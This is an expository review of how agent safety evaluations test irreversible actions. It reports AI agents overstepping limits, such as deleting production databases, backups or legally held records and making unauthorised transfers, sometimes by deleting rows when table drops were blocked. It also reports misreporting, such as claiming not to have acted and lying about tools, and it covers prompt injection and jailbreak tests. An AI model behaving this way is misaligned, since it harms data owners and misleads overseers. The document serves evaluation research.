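# Simulated decision points in agent evaluations: what they capture about real long-horizon behaviour and what they miss

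## What a decision-point test is and what it estimates

A decision-point test examines an AI agent at a single step where it could take an action that nobody can easily undo, such as deleting data or sending money. Researchers give the model a record of everything that led up to that step and ask for its next action. The test ends there, without carrying out the action or the rest of the task. These tests are useful because agents now work for hours in real systems and may face a dangerous choice only once in many tasks, so waiting for one to go wrong on a live server would be slow and could do real damage. Researchers disagree about how much the model's answer reveals about its behaviour over those hours of real work.

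An agent, in this sense, is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or an email account, over many steps. Suppose a small company asks one to free space on a server whose disk is 94% full. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, the harness, turns some of that text into commands, runs them and feeds the results back, together with standing instructions and any notes from earlier sessions. (Usage varies: Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, call this layer the scaffold and keep "harness" for the infrastructure that hosts and grades an evaluation.)

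The agent lists the largest directories, empties a cache and removes some old logs, which brings the disk down to 88% full, but the company wanted 80%. It then finds a 200-gigabyte database of old orders. No program has written to the database for five weeks, but its name appears in the configuration file of a quarterly billing job. The test stops here. A run's trajectory is the full record of the instructions, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the responses of tools and users. The prefix is the part of the trajectory up to this moment, and the decision point is the step that comes next. The agent could delete the database, check which programs connect to it, ask the person who set the task, or leave it alone and report that the disk is still too full. No command runs, whichever option it chooses. A researcher, or a second language model acting as judge, labels the reply. If the model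 answers the same prefix fifty times and chooses deletion in three of them, the measured deletion rate is 6%.

The example is invented but plausible. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran small open-weight models against live test databases. In one task, disk usage was at 95% and the agent was told to reduce it, "whatever is taking the most room". Agents often dropped a backup copy of the orders table, which was the easiest space to reclaim. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which an agent mistakes a folder of active restore points for backups still being prepared and deletes them all with a command its permissions allow.

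### When an action counts as irreversible

The command alone doesn't determine whether deleting that database is irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by what it would take to recover from them. The last column of the table below applies these classes to the storage example.

| Class | Criterion | In the storage example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Listing directories |
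| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, whoever is acting can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private settings file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Emptying a cache that programs can rebuild |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Deleting the database when only the cloud provider has a copy |
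| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, destruction beyond recovery, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Deleting the only copy |

In the chapters that follow, "irreversible" covers R3 and R4, meaning effects that can't be undone or can be undone only at heavy cost. The boundary is less firm than it looks in a table. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 real tools with AI assistance. One of them then went through 150 of the tools, again with AI suggestions, and rated 148. His ratings matched the draft for 75 tools and were higher for 67. Many of the differences depended on assumptions about the tool's surroundings, such as who could carry out the recovery.

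Backups are the most obvious of these surroundings. On Apache Cassandra, a database that by default takes a snapshot of a table before emptying or dropping it, the agents of Kaya and colleagues destroyed protected rows in 62 of 432 trials, and a recovery drill restored all of them. On MySQL they destroyed such rows in 66 of 432 trials and none were recovered, although in about half of those trials only the backup copy was lost. (The researchers had purged MySQL's change log before each trial, so recovery might be possible on a real server.) Even the same sequence of statements can have different results on different databases. If an agent opens a transaction, drops a table and then rolls the transaction back, PostgreSQL restores the table, but MySQL does not, because it commits the transaction before the drop.

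Permissions limit both what an agent can destroy and who can repair the damage. In February 2026 a coding agent working for the data-science community DataTalks.Club deleted its production database on Amazon's cloud, along with the automated snapshots. Kaya and colleagues recount that the data was recovered a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. This recovery is R3 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale, because the agent's owner could not have done it alone. Narrowing the agent's own rights is only a partial safeguard. When the researchers withheld the right to drop or empty whole tables, some agents on the free-space task instead deleted rows from the same table, which they were still permitted to do. This happened in 6 of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

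Then there is time. ClickHouse, another database, lets its operator reverse a dropped table for 480 seconds by default, so the same mistake is trivial if someone notices at once and permanent if they notice after lunch. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts this into a formula borrowed from credit risk:

recoverability = P(someone detects the error in time) × P(remedy works, once detected)

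severity = magnitude of the harm × (1 − recoverability)

If the chance of noticing in time is 50% and the chance that the remedy then works is 90%, recoverability is 0.45, and more than half of the harm remains. Delay also makes the remedy worse. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved copy of a whole file erased a colleague's later edits in every case where there were any.

If the prefix does not establish whether a backup exists, and the agent cannot find out, a test writer who labels "delete the database" as irreversible is assuming that there is no backup.

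### What stands between the choice and the act

In the storage example, a person might still step in if software asks for confirmation before the deletion runs, but often none does. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, looked for a confirmation step in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Under this standard, a server offers the tools, and a host application runs the model and forwards its calls. Either the server or the host could ask the user to confirm a call before it runs.

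The researchers started from 29,242 GitHub repositories in the protocol's official registry and narrowed them to 17,554 public ones in three programming languages. They took the 200 most popular and 800 others at random, and read the source code without running it. A rule-based program flagged 1,995 tools as possibly destructive. The researchers set aside 100 used to develop the program and drew 366 of the remaining 1,895. Two language models from different makers labelled each tool independently, and a third settled disagreements. That left 269 destructive tools. Two human annotators checked a sample of 60 labels blind and agreed about the type of confirmation in 58. In 40 repositories where the researchers listed every tool, the rule-based program had failed to flag 83% of the destructive ones, so the researchers corrected the estimate for this.

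In the study, 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% interval 82 to 95). About 70% have nothing at all, and another 20% have only a label marking them as destructive. Most of the rest accept a flag that the model can set itself. Less than 1% prompt a human for confirmation. Hosts usually don't make up for this, since 32 of 41 open-source hosts and developer kits have no approval step in their default setup.

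This is a count of tools under default settings, so it does not directly measure how often agents call them or how many operators switch confirmation on. "Destructive" is a broad category that includes sending messages and running arbitrary commands. Human annotators judged some of the labelled actions reversible or harmless, and excluding those would shrink the destructive group by about 12%. Still, the finding affects how to read a decision-point test. Where no confirmation is required, the model's choice takes effect directly. In live runs on a server without a confirmation step, Yao and colleagues planted an instruction to delete an extra note, and all 180 deletions that the models attempted went through. Where a person has to approve the action, a smaller share of choices leads to damage. How much smaller depends on how often that person refuses, which a test of the model alone cannot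 measure.

### Where decision points come from

Researchers can write a decision point from scratch, as in the storage example. They choose every detail, so they can add a backup or take away a warning and see whether the answer changes. They can also test the events that matter most, which are rare in real use, without waiting for them to happen.

A decision-point test can also start from an existing trajectory, cut just before the dangerous step. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) does this with edited benchmark records and asks the model for its next thought and action. The earlier steps then come from an actual run, although usually another model's run on an artificial task.

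The remaining source is real use. In a replay, researchers take a prefix from the logs of a deployed system and have the model under test generate a new next step. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) did this with ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A random sample of traffic keeps the proportions of real use, but a sample of sessions that ended badly does not. *Claude Code*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test that used selected sessions. Anthropic took internal coding sessions in which a model had behaved destructively, for instance by deleting files without permission, and cut them just before the destructive action. This is a good way to find out whether a new model repeats an old one's mistakes, but it cannot show how common those mistakes are, because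 every session in the set contains one.

In a whole run, the agent works from the first instruction to the end of the task, in a sandbox or a live system. It produces its own history and may never reach the database. It may also do damage at a step that no designer anticipated. The log of the run records details that the final score omits. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting an entire Git branch.

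In a test that falls between a single answer and a whole run, researchers restore a saved moment and let the agent continue from there. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, distinguish two parts of that moment: the state of the environment (files, databases, running processes) and the history that the agent sees. A text-only test supplies only the history. The history may mention a database, but none exists, so an agent that asks for the list of connections gets either no reply or an invented one. The environment is also hard to restore accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored snapshots of 24 states, with a fixed script in place of a model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 when they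 failed 20% of the time, because the snapshots had left out the position of a random-number stream. The final scores never differed, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

### Visit rate and commit rate

What an operator wants to know is how many irreversible acts to expect from an agent over some amount of work. Two quantities decide it. The visit rate is the number of times per task that an agent in real use arrives at a given kind of decision point. The commit rate is the share of those visits at which it takes the irreversible action. Over N tasks:

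expected irreversible acts = N × Σ (visit rate × commit rate)

The sum runs over the kinds of decision point, such as databases that may be in use and payments to unfamiliar accounts. Suppose the company gives its agent 10,000 storage tasks, and in 2% of them the agent comes once to a database that may still be in use. That makes 200 visits to this decision point. If the agent deletes the database on 5% of those visits, the company should expect 10 deletions. Suppose the agent also has an email account, and in one task out of ten it could send a confidential file to an outsider. If it does so on one visit in a thousand, the company should also expect one leaked file. The formula concerns averages and holds even if the visits cluster in a few tasks.

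A decision-point test starts with the agent already at the decision point, so it can only estimate the commit rate. The overall deletion rate depends just as much on the visit rate. With the commit rate fixed at 5%, a visit rate of 0.2% gives one deletion in 10,000 tasks, and a visit rate of 20% gives 100. The visit rate also depends on the model and the harness, so an evaluator can't measure it once for a server and reuse it. An agent that finds enough space among the old logs never reaches the database, and a new model or a different harness may search in a different order.

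*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) measures the two factors separately. One hazard it tests is an injection, an instruction planted where the agent might read it. The planted text reached the agent in 53.4% of 33,814 runs. The agent went wrong in 20.4% of the runs where the text arrived and in 0.2% of those where it did not. Multiplying the first two percentages gives a failure rate of roughly 11% over all runs. For the model GLM-5 alone, the rate was 16% over all runs and 33% over the runs in which the text arrived. The 33% corresponds to a commit rate, and an operator who read it as a rate per task would double their estimate of the damage. For another hazard, concerning authority, agents went wrong in 7.1% of the runs in which the planted cue never reached them, since an agent can pay the wrong party without any prompting. Visits therefore have to include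 every opportunity for the act, including those the designer did not plant.

The commit rate is itself an average. Real visits to the database differ: sometimes there is a warning in the configuration file, sometimes the user is impatient, sometimes the agent carries notes from last week. If p(x) is the share of real visits that take place in situation x, and c(x) is the commit rate in that situation, then

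commit rate in real use = Σ p(x) × c(x)

A test replaces the real mix of situations, p(x), with its own. Its result equals the real rate if the two mixes are the same or if the agent behaves the same way in every situation, and otherwise could match it only by chance.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) shows how much the situations can differ. A user asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 to apply storage rules that would delete old files, and the agent could first check the rules against the real inventory. In ten runs without any memory of earlier work, it checked each time, found that the rules would destroy eleven years of correspondence under a legal preservation order, and stopped. In ten more runs, it had a note in memory from an earlier job, the deletion of a scheduled task, and it skipped the check and deleted the records every time. Ten runs per condition give only rough estimates of the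 two rates, but the gap between them is very large. If these rates held in the storage example and 5% of real visits came with such a note, the commit rate would be 5%. All ten expected deletions would come from those visits, and a test with clean histories would predict none.

In measurement theory, construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. This was a problem for Kaya and colleagues on three of their databases, where the models completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks. A low rate of damage there may reflect lack of skill as much as caution, and a more skilled model with the same inclinations could do more damage. Their count of "attempted damage" overstated the tendency to do damage, because it registered an attempt in 90% of the trials of a control task that had asked for a deletion. External validity is whether a result holds outside the test,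 in this case in deployment. The memory example can have construct validity, because the agent without the note really was careful in all ten trials, but its rate of zero would still be wrong for a company whose agents keep notes.

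## The case for constructed scenarios

Constructed scenarios are good at isolating a cause. In the memory experiment, the setup of the careful runs and the destructive ones differed only in the note from an earlier job, so the note explains the difference in behaviour. This would be much harder to learn from logs of real sessions, because agents that carry notes probably also do longer jobs, for different users and with different tools.

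Constructed scenarios also let researchers test actions that would be too risky to test on real systems, because mistakes do no real harm. In the simulated environments that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for *AGENTABSTAIN*, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped them.

A written scenario can save a lot of time because it supplies all the needed visits at once. Without one, an evaluator who wants to watch fifty visits to a doubtful database needs about 2,500 tasks at the 2% visit rate of the storage example, or half a million if the situation comes up once in 10,000 tasks.

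### Why a contrast can survive a wrong rate

An evaluator can learn from a constructed scenario without believing that its rates match real use. Suppose a model deletes the database on 12% of real visits, but on only 4% when the configuration file carries a warning. Suppose also that something artificial about the test makes the model warier. If the wariness lowers both rates by 3 points, the test gives 9% and 1%. Both figures are wrong, but the difference is still 8 points, because the error cancels:

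(real rate without warning + error) − (real rate with warning + error) = real difference

If the wariness halves both rates instead, the test gives 6% and 2%. The difference shrinks to 4 points, but deletion is still three times as common without the warning. That is often enough information for an operator to decide whether warnings are worth adding.

The argument fails when the artificial setting affects one version more than the other. A warning next to a tempting database might look like part of a test and lead the model to behave perfectly in that version alone. The test would then give 12% and 0%, and overstate the warning's effect. The argument also requires the two versions to differ in only one respect, which is hard to arrange in ordinary prose because changing one fact tends to change what the reader infers about others.

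### Editing one thing at a time

Shang and colleagues built the benchmark AURA-Eval to make such edits systematically. They began with R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent trajectories drawn from older benchmarks and expert-written cases. They kept the 157 in which the danger arises during ordinary work, without an attacker, and used these as seeds.

Language models tagged two steps in each seed. The risk trigger is the step where the dangerous information enters, always in a message from the user or a response from the environment. The execution point is the agent's first later action that determines whether the outcome is safe. If the agent reads a private file and then posts it publicly, the execution point is the posting. The researchers cut every seed at the trigger. If the user or the environment supplied more information before the execution point, they made another cut after the last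 such message. In a smart-home example, the early cut tests whether a model notices that some devices should stay on, and the later cut tests whether it leaves the refrigerator and the security camera on once it has seen the list of devices. The cuts produced 211 prefixes, 157 early and 54 late.

Claude Opus 4.6 then rewrote the prefixes, changing one property at a time. Six of these properties, the risk mechanisms, determine how bad the outcome would be: how harmful the action's direct result is, how many people or records it touches, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can intercept the action, and whether it can be undone. Five further properties make the danger harder to notice, for example by disguising it in jargon. Claude could alter only what came from the user and the environment. The earlier agent's thoughts and actions had to stay the same word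 for word, so that every version of a scenario followed the same earlier behaviour. Three models reviewed the 916 results, and a majority accepted 650 of them.

Freezing the agent's steps makes versions of a scenario easier to compare, but those steps may not match the scenario after it is changed. In one seed, the user wants every line of a file posted as a tweet, and the second line contains a Social Security number. A rewrite made that line harmless, but the agent's earlier reasoning still described it as a Social Security number and planned to post it, so the reviewers rejected that version. In earlier audits, people had found the same fault in other scenarios, as well as risk mechanisms that changed together when only one was supposed to change.

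The last step was to write pairs of scenarios. In one scenario, every action that fulfils the user's request also causes the harm, so the agent should refuse, ask, warn or propose something else. In the other, at least one action fulfils the request safely. In one pair, the user wants the agent to create an Ethereum account, transfer 100 Ether and email the account's private key, which would give control of the account to anyone who read the email. In the safe version, the user wants the public address emailed instead. The benchmark has 1,249 items, 625 with a safe path and 624 without, and includes 408 matched pairs.

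Shang and colleagues gave the items to 20 models, each of which wrote one thought and one action per item. Three language models judged whether the thought recognised the risk, what kind of action followed and whether that action was safe. The safety judges saw a description of the intended risk, but the tested models did not. The judges' labels are usable but imperfect. On 84 answers that people had also labelled, a larger panel of five judges agreed with the human verdict on safety 79% of the time.

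### What changed the models' choices

The five frontier models acted unsafely on 5.4% to 7.4% of items with a safe path and 26.8% to 40.0% of items without one. The difference is at least as clear in the matched pairs alone, where the ranges are 1.7% to 3.4% and 29.8% to 39.7%. All 20 models acted unsafely more often without a safe path, and the gap remains when the error margins allow for the many items that share a seed.

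A model can have a gap of this kind without noticing the difference between the two versions. An agent that always did exactly as it was told would have one of the largest gaps, because it would act unsafely on nearly every item without a safe path and on few of the others. The general-purpose open-weight models were closer to this than the frontier models, with unsafe rates of 57.9% to 82.6% where no safe path existed. On those items, the frontier models departed from the request more often, most commonly by proposing an alternative. Where a safe path existed, they rarely refused outright. Flat refusals made up at most 2.9% of their safe answers, compared with 10.7% for RealSafe-R1 32B, a model tuned for safety.

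The overall unsafe rate is much less informative. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 16.9%, but the researchers designed half of the items to have no safe path. If only one item in ten had lacked a safe path, and the model had behaved the same on each kind of item, its rate would have been about 9%.

For each risk mechanism, the table shows the number of items and the selected models' mean unsafe rate on items with no safe path.

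| Risk mechanism | Example of the change | Items | Mean unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity | A $500 transfer becomes $500,000 | 106 | 38% |
| Scale | One recipient becomes all employees | 84 | 57% |
| Target susceptibility | Operational logs become health records | 129 | 41% |
| System dependency | A personal draft becomes a company-wide template | 73 | 57% or less |
| Oversight | A required confirmation disappears | 71 | 60% |
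| Reversibility | A recoverable deletion becomes permanent | 112 | 57% or less |

These rates are not a fair comparison between mechanisms, because not every seed could take every edit. For oversight and scale, Shang and colleagues also made the comparison the design is meant for, taking scenarios that a model had handled safely in the original version and checking what it did after the edit. The model's behaviour became unsafe in 45 of 86 such cases (52.3%) after oversight was removed, and in 14 of 78 (17.9%) after the scale was increased. A model close to the line between safe and unsafe behaviour may answer the same scenario differently on a second attempt, so some of these cases would have become unsafe without any edit. If chance has a similar effect in both sets, the figure for scale suggests that chance accounts for no more than about a third of the oversight result.

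The 86 cases come from nine models, which varied widely in how often they changed from safe to unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 2 of 10 cases, and Qwen3 32B in 8 of 9. The four frontier models did so in 16 of 44 cases (36%), which is a better guide than the overall rate of 52.3% for anyone deploying one of them.

Some of the edits also changed more than oversight. In the example that Shang and colleagues describe in detail, a user asks an agent to send a customer file to a marketing agency, but to check it for sensitive data first. In the edited version, the user approves sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and will be unavailable. Eight of the nine models held back or looked at the file in the original version, and all nine shared it after the edit. The user's permission, the description of the data as harmless, and the user's absence could each have made the difference,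 and some people would say that an agent with explicit permission did nothing wrong. The result shows that models' caution depends heavily on what the user says about supervision, but it is weaker evidence that the absence of a supervisor alone makes them reckless.

There is less evidence on reversibility, although it has more items than any other mechanism except target susceptibility. Oversight and scale have the highest mean unsafe rates, so the rate for reversibility is no higher than 57%. Shang and colleagues did not count how many safe cases turned unsafe when the action became permanent. They also do not report how often a model that goes ahead with a recoverable action stops when it learns that the action is permanent, which would matter more to an operator. A model can stop in a similar way when the intensity of harm increases. In one scenario, the user wants a computer shut down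 at midnight. The agent went ahead despite a warning that a video editor was still open, but it waited when the scenario was edited to replace the video editor with a half-finished database migration.

Reversibility is also unusually hard to edit cleanly, because it depends on recovery arrangements that a scenario may misdescribe. Waghmare and Sufi had provisionally rated a Git commit as restorable, but when they tried the documented way of undoing one during an unfinished merge, it did not restore the full state of the merge. A scenario writer who calls such a commit reversible would be testing the model against a false description.

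Shang and colleagues also retested four models on 150 of the scenarios, this time without requiring a written thought before the action. The overall unsafe rate rose in every model, by between 0.6 and 10.7 points. Each model was still much less safe where no safe path existed, so the direction of the contrast stayed the same, but its size changed. The gap grew from 16 points to about 31 for GPT-5.4 and fell from about 23 points to 16 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the change of format reversed which of the two had the larger gap. With 75 scenarios on each side, some of this is noise, but it is a reason not to read much into the exact size of a contrast.

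### Letting the actions run

No command runs in AURA-Eval, which makes careful agents hard to score. A careful agent often gathers information before it acts, but the test ends before it can use what it finds. The judges then have to estimate what it would have done next. Their instructions allow them to label a step unsafe if it moves towards the harm, even if no harm has happened yet. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1, 15% of all unsafe labels went to steps that only gathered information, with no sign in the reasoning that the model had seen the risk. Some of those agents might have found the problem and stopped. The unsafe rate is therefore probably higher than the rate at which agents would commit to the harmful action.

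A constructed scenario can avoid this by letting the agent carry on. Liu and colleagues wrote 263 pairs of tasks for 42 simulated environments with working tools. The agent should do the task in one version of each pair, while in the other a single change to the request, environment or tools gives it a reason to hold back, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions, a failed tool or an emerging risk. In 97 of the pairs, the agent can discover the reason only by using its tools. These are whole runs, although researchers designed everything in them.

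A program checks whether the agent called any tool that would make the critical change, and a language model judges the agent's final message. On tasks that change something, an agent that should hold back passes only if it avoids the critical action and either says it is declining or asks for clarification. To score on a pair, the agent has to act in one version and hold back in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

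Across 17 models in four harnesses, the average score was 45.7% and the highest was 59.5%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of those where they should have held back. Claude Opus 4.7 came within a tenth of a point of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It passed 79.0% of the tasks that called for restraint, compared with Gemini's 65.4%, but was well behind on the ordinary ones. A test made up only of dangerous situations would have ranked Opus far above Gemini and would not have shown the ordinary tasks that Opus failed to do.

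Liu and colleagues also compared tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, with tasks that only called for a report. The models correctly held back in 58.5% of the first group and 61.8% of the second, and refused in words about equally often (63% and 62%). If models took extra care with lasting changes, they should have held back more often in the first group. This is the closest either benchmark comes to a clear result on irreversible actions, but it is only approximate, because the two groups contain different tasks and many changes, such as writing a new file, are easy to undo.

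In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back, it carried out the critical action and then claimed it had not. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each made an unauthorised $500 transfer after acknowledging that the tool for verifying it was missing. These two models acted and then claimed they had not in about one in ten of their runs on tasks that would change something.

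Because of this pattern, it matters where researchers place the decision point. They can catch the mistake if they cut the flight trajectory before the cancellation, but if they cut it where the contradiction comes up in the agent's own account, the flight has already been cancelled and the model's next message is a sensible-looking refusal. A judge who reads only the closing message of a whole run would miss the mistake too. Even the combined scoring counted 17 of the 115 runs as passes, because they came from report-only tasks, where the judge of the message decides alone.

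Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model. When they repeated the tasks three times for two of the models, individual results changed from run to run, but overall scores moved by about 3 points or less. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable than any single case, including the more alarming ones.

### Written actions and executed ones

These runs might suggest that a model's words predict its actions poorly, and that a text-only decision point is therefore of little use. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) studied this mismatch directly in *Mind the GAP*. They gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and medicine, and asked them to do things they should not do. Most requests used jailbreaks, wording designed to get around safety training. A program recorded forbidden tool calls and searched the final message for refusal phrases.

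All six models sometimes made the forbidden call and then refused in words. This happened in 219 runs even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised. About 4,500 jailbreak runs used that prompt, so at most one in twenty ended this way. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the message that came after all the tool calls had finished, so a model that queried patient records and then declined to hand them over would count. That is much like cancelling the flight and then objecting.

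Their result is a good reason not to score agents on refusals in prose. It applies less to AURA-Eval, where the model has to write a single executable step, such as a command or a tool call, and the judges label that step. A model inclined to query the records can write the query. Neither study tested whether the model writes the same step that it would have sent to a working tool. Testing this would require giving one model the same prefix through two interfaces, one that takes the action as text and one that executes it.

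There is reason to expect some difference between a model's behaviour in a text scenario and in a live task. Shang and colleagues tell the model to assume it has all the access the scenario implies and to leave out general disclaimers about what it can do. A deployed harness might not give these instructions. Rewriting a live task as a text scenario also changes a good deal of wording, and Cartagena and Teixeira found that the wording of the system prompt alone changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 points, depending on the model.

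A model cannot sense whether a command is live. It learns about consequences only from the text that comes back. In one condition of the same experiment, software blocked forbidden calls, and in another it only recorded them. The models were not told beforehand that blocking was on, and it had no detectable effect on how often they attempted forbidden calls. If a constructed prefix reads exactly like a live session, the next action should therefore be the same. Such a prefix is hard to write because real sessions are long and untidy in ways that invented ones seldom are.

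People know when a choice is hypothetical, and researchers have compared what they say they would do with what they actually do. *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared survey answers with secret-ballot votes in Swiss towns on individual citizenship applications. The survey described similar applicants and varied details such as country of origin. In the best survey design, the effects of these details were within about 2 percentage points, on average, of their effects in the real votes. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) found less agreement. Participants who believed that five mice were about to receive an electric shock could press a button to send it to a single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Of these participants, 84% pressed the button, while 66%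 of those who only imagined the situation said they would. People's answers to a set of standard trolley dilemmas did not predict what they did with the mice. Together, the studies suggest that hypothetical choices can show how changing a detail affects behaviour, but may be unreliable for estimating how often people will act or predicting who will. Similarly, a test of AI agents could correctly find that a warning reduces deletions, but give the wrong deletion rate and rank the models in the wrong order.

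## The case for replaying decisions from real use

A constructed test can get a rate wrong because its author has to guess how often each kind of situation comes up. An evaluator can avoid this guess by drawing prefixes at random from logs of a deployed system's recent traffic. Impatient users, missing backups and notes from last week then turn up about as often as they do in real use, along with combinations that nobody would have thought to write. The sample supplies the real mix of situations, p(x), so the evaluator only has to find out what the new model does in them.

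Sampling decisions from real use also lets evaluators make forecasts that can be checked. An evaluator who predicts a certain fault in 20 of every 100,000 replies can count the faults after release. A finding that a model deleted the database in 6% of invented scenarios cannot be checked this way, because it does not predict how often the model will do so in real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made and checked forecasts of fault rates for several ChatGPT models.

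### From old conversations to a forecast

When OpenAI is about to replace one model with another, the method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, using software as close as possible to the live product.
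3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions that a grading model will follow for each one, and record the share of replies that it flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

Using the same graders before and after makes the comparison fairly robust to grading mistakes. If a grader misses half of all cases in both sets, both rates will be too low, but the forecast can still match the outcome.

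These forecasts count misbehaviour per reply, so they reflect both the visit rate and the commit rate. The replay starts from the user's message rather than just before the dangerous step, so whether the new model reaches that step depends on what it does within the reply. The assistant's earlier turns in the conversation still come from the old model.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and made forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They included only conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and excluded business accounts, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content or the handling of vulnerable users, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished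 work it has not done. None is an irreversible action in the sense used here, so the results are evidence about the method but only indirect evidence about agents that delete things.

### How the forecasts turned out

OpenAI already compared models before release using Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at the harmful-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

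Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply to the collection's prompts, so the results indicated no direction. It's fair to count these as misses, because a test that always scores zero is no help. But without extremism the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 for Challenging Prompts, which is a much smaller lead and rests on very few cases.

The forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of model and behaviour, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The actual rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, and any method that separates common faults from rare ones will correlate well over such a range. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, while using GPT-5.2's old rates unchanged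 gives about 0.87.

Carrying over the old rates is therefore the baseline that replay has to beat, and Williams and colleagues preregistered this comparison as their main test. They scored each method by how probable its forecasts made the actual counts. Replay did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average (p = 0.66, meaning that if the methods were equally good, replay would come out at least this far ahead by chance about two times in three). The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

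| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the rate had tripled, which could not have been predicted from the old figures. On average, though, the bad forecast for fabricated facts slightly more than cancels this gain, and without calculator hacking, replay and the old figures would be about equally accurate. Replay did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 that were more stable. This pattern is useful in a safety test, since developers most need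 to know about large changes. But nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, so an evaluator can't use replay for those and the old figures for the rest.

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast of how common this would be in GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, the worst error for that model. When the behaviour first appeared, in GPT-5.1, an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. Replay can evidently reveal a behaviour and still give a badly wrong estimate of how common it is. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post on the same research, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and the largest errors were roughly ten times that.

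The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also less firmly fixed in advance than the five steps suggest. The team registered a set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the software and registered a new set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Compared with the old rates, the March forecasts gave p = 0.64 and the April ones 0.20. The team then found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and correcting this raised the p-value to its final 0.66. Compared with Challenging Prompts, the p-value went from 0.13 to 0.006, and then to 0.047 after another correction. Williams and colleagues publish all these numbers and say that the last one doesn't count as confirmation. The March forecasts, which were registered before the release, had no clear advantage over either alternative.

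### Test environment or old conversations

A forecast can fail because the test software differs from the live product, or because people's conversations with the old model differ from those with the new one. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it answer prefixes from its own real conversations. The model and the prefixes now matched real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the test environment. The total error is then a product of two ratios, in which every rate is GPT-5.4's:

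forecast ÷ actual rate = (test rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes ÷ test rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes) × (test rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes ÷ actual rate)

The first ratio measures the effect of using old conversations, and the second measures the effect of the test environment. If the first is 2 and the second is ½, the forecast will look perfect even though each part of the method is off by a factor of two.

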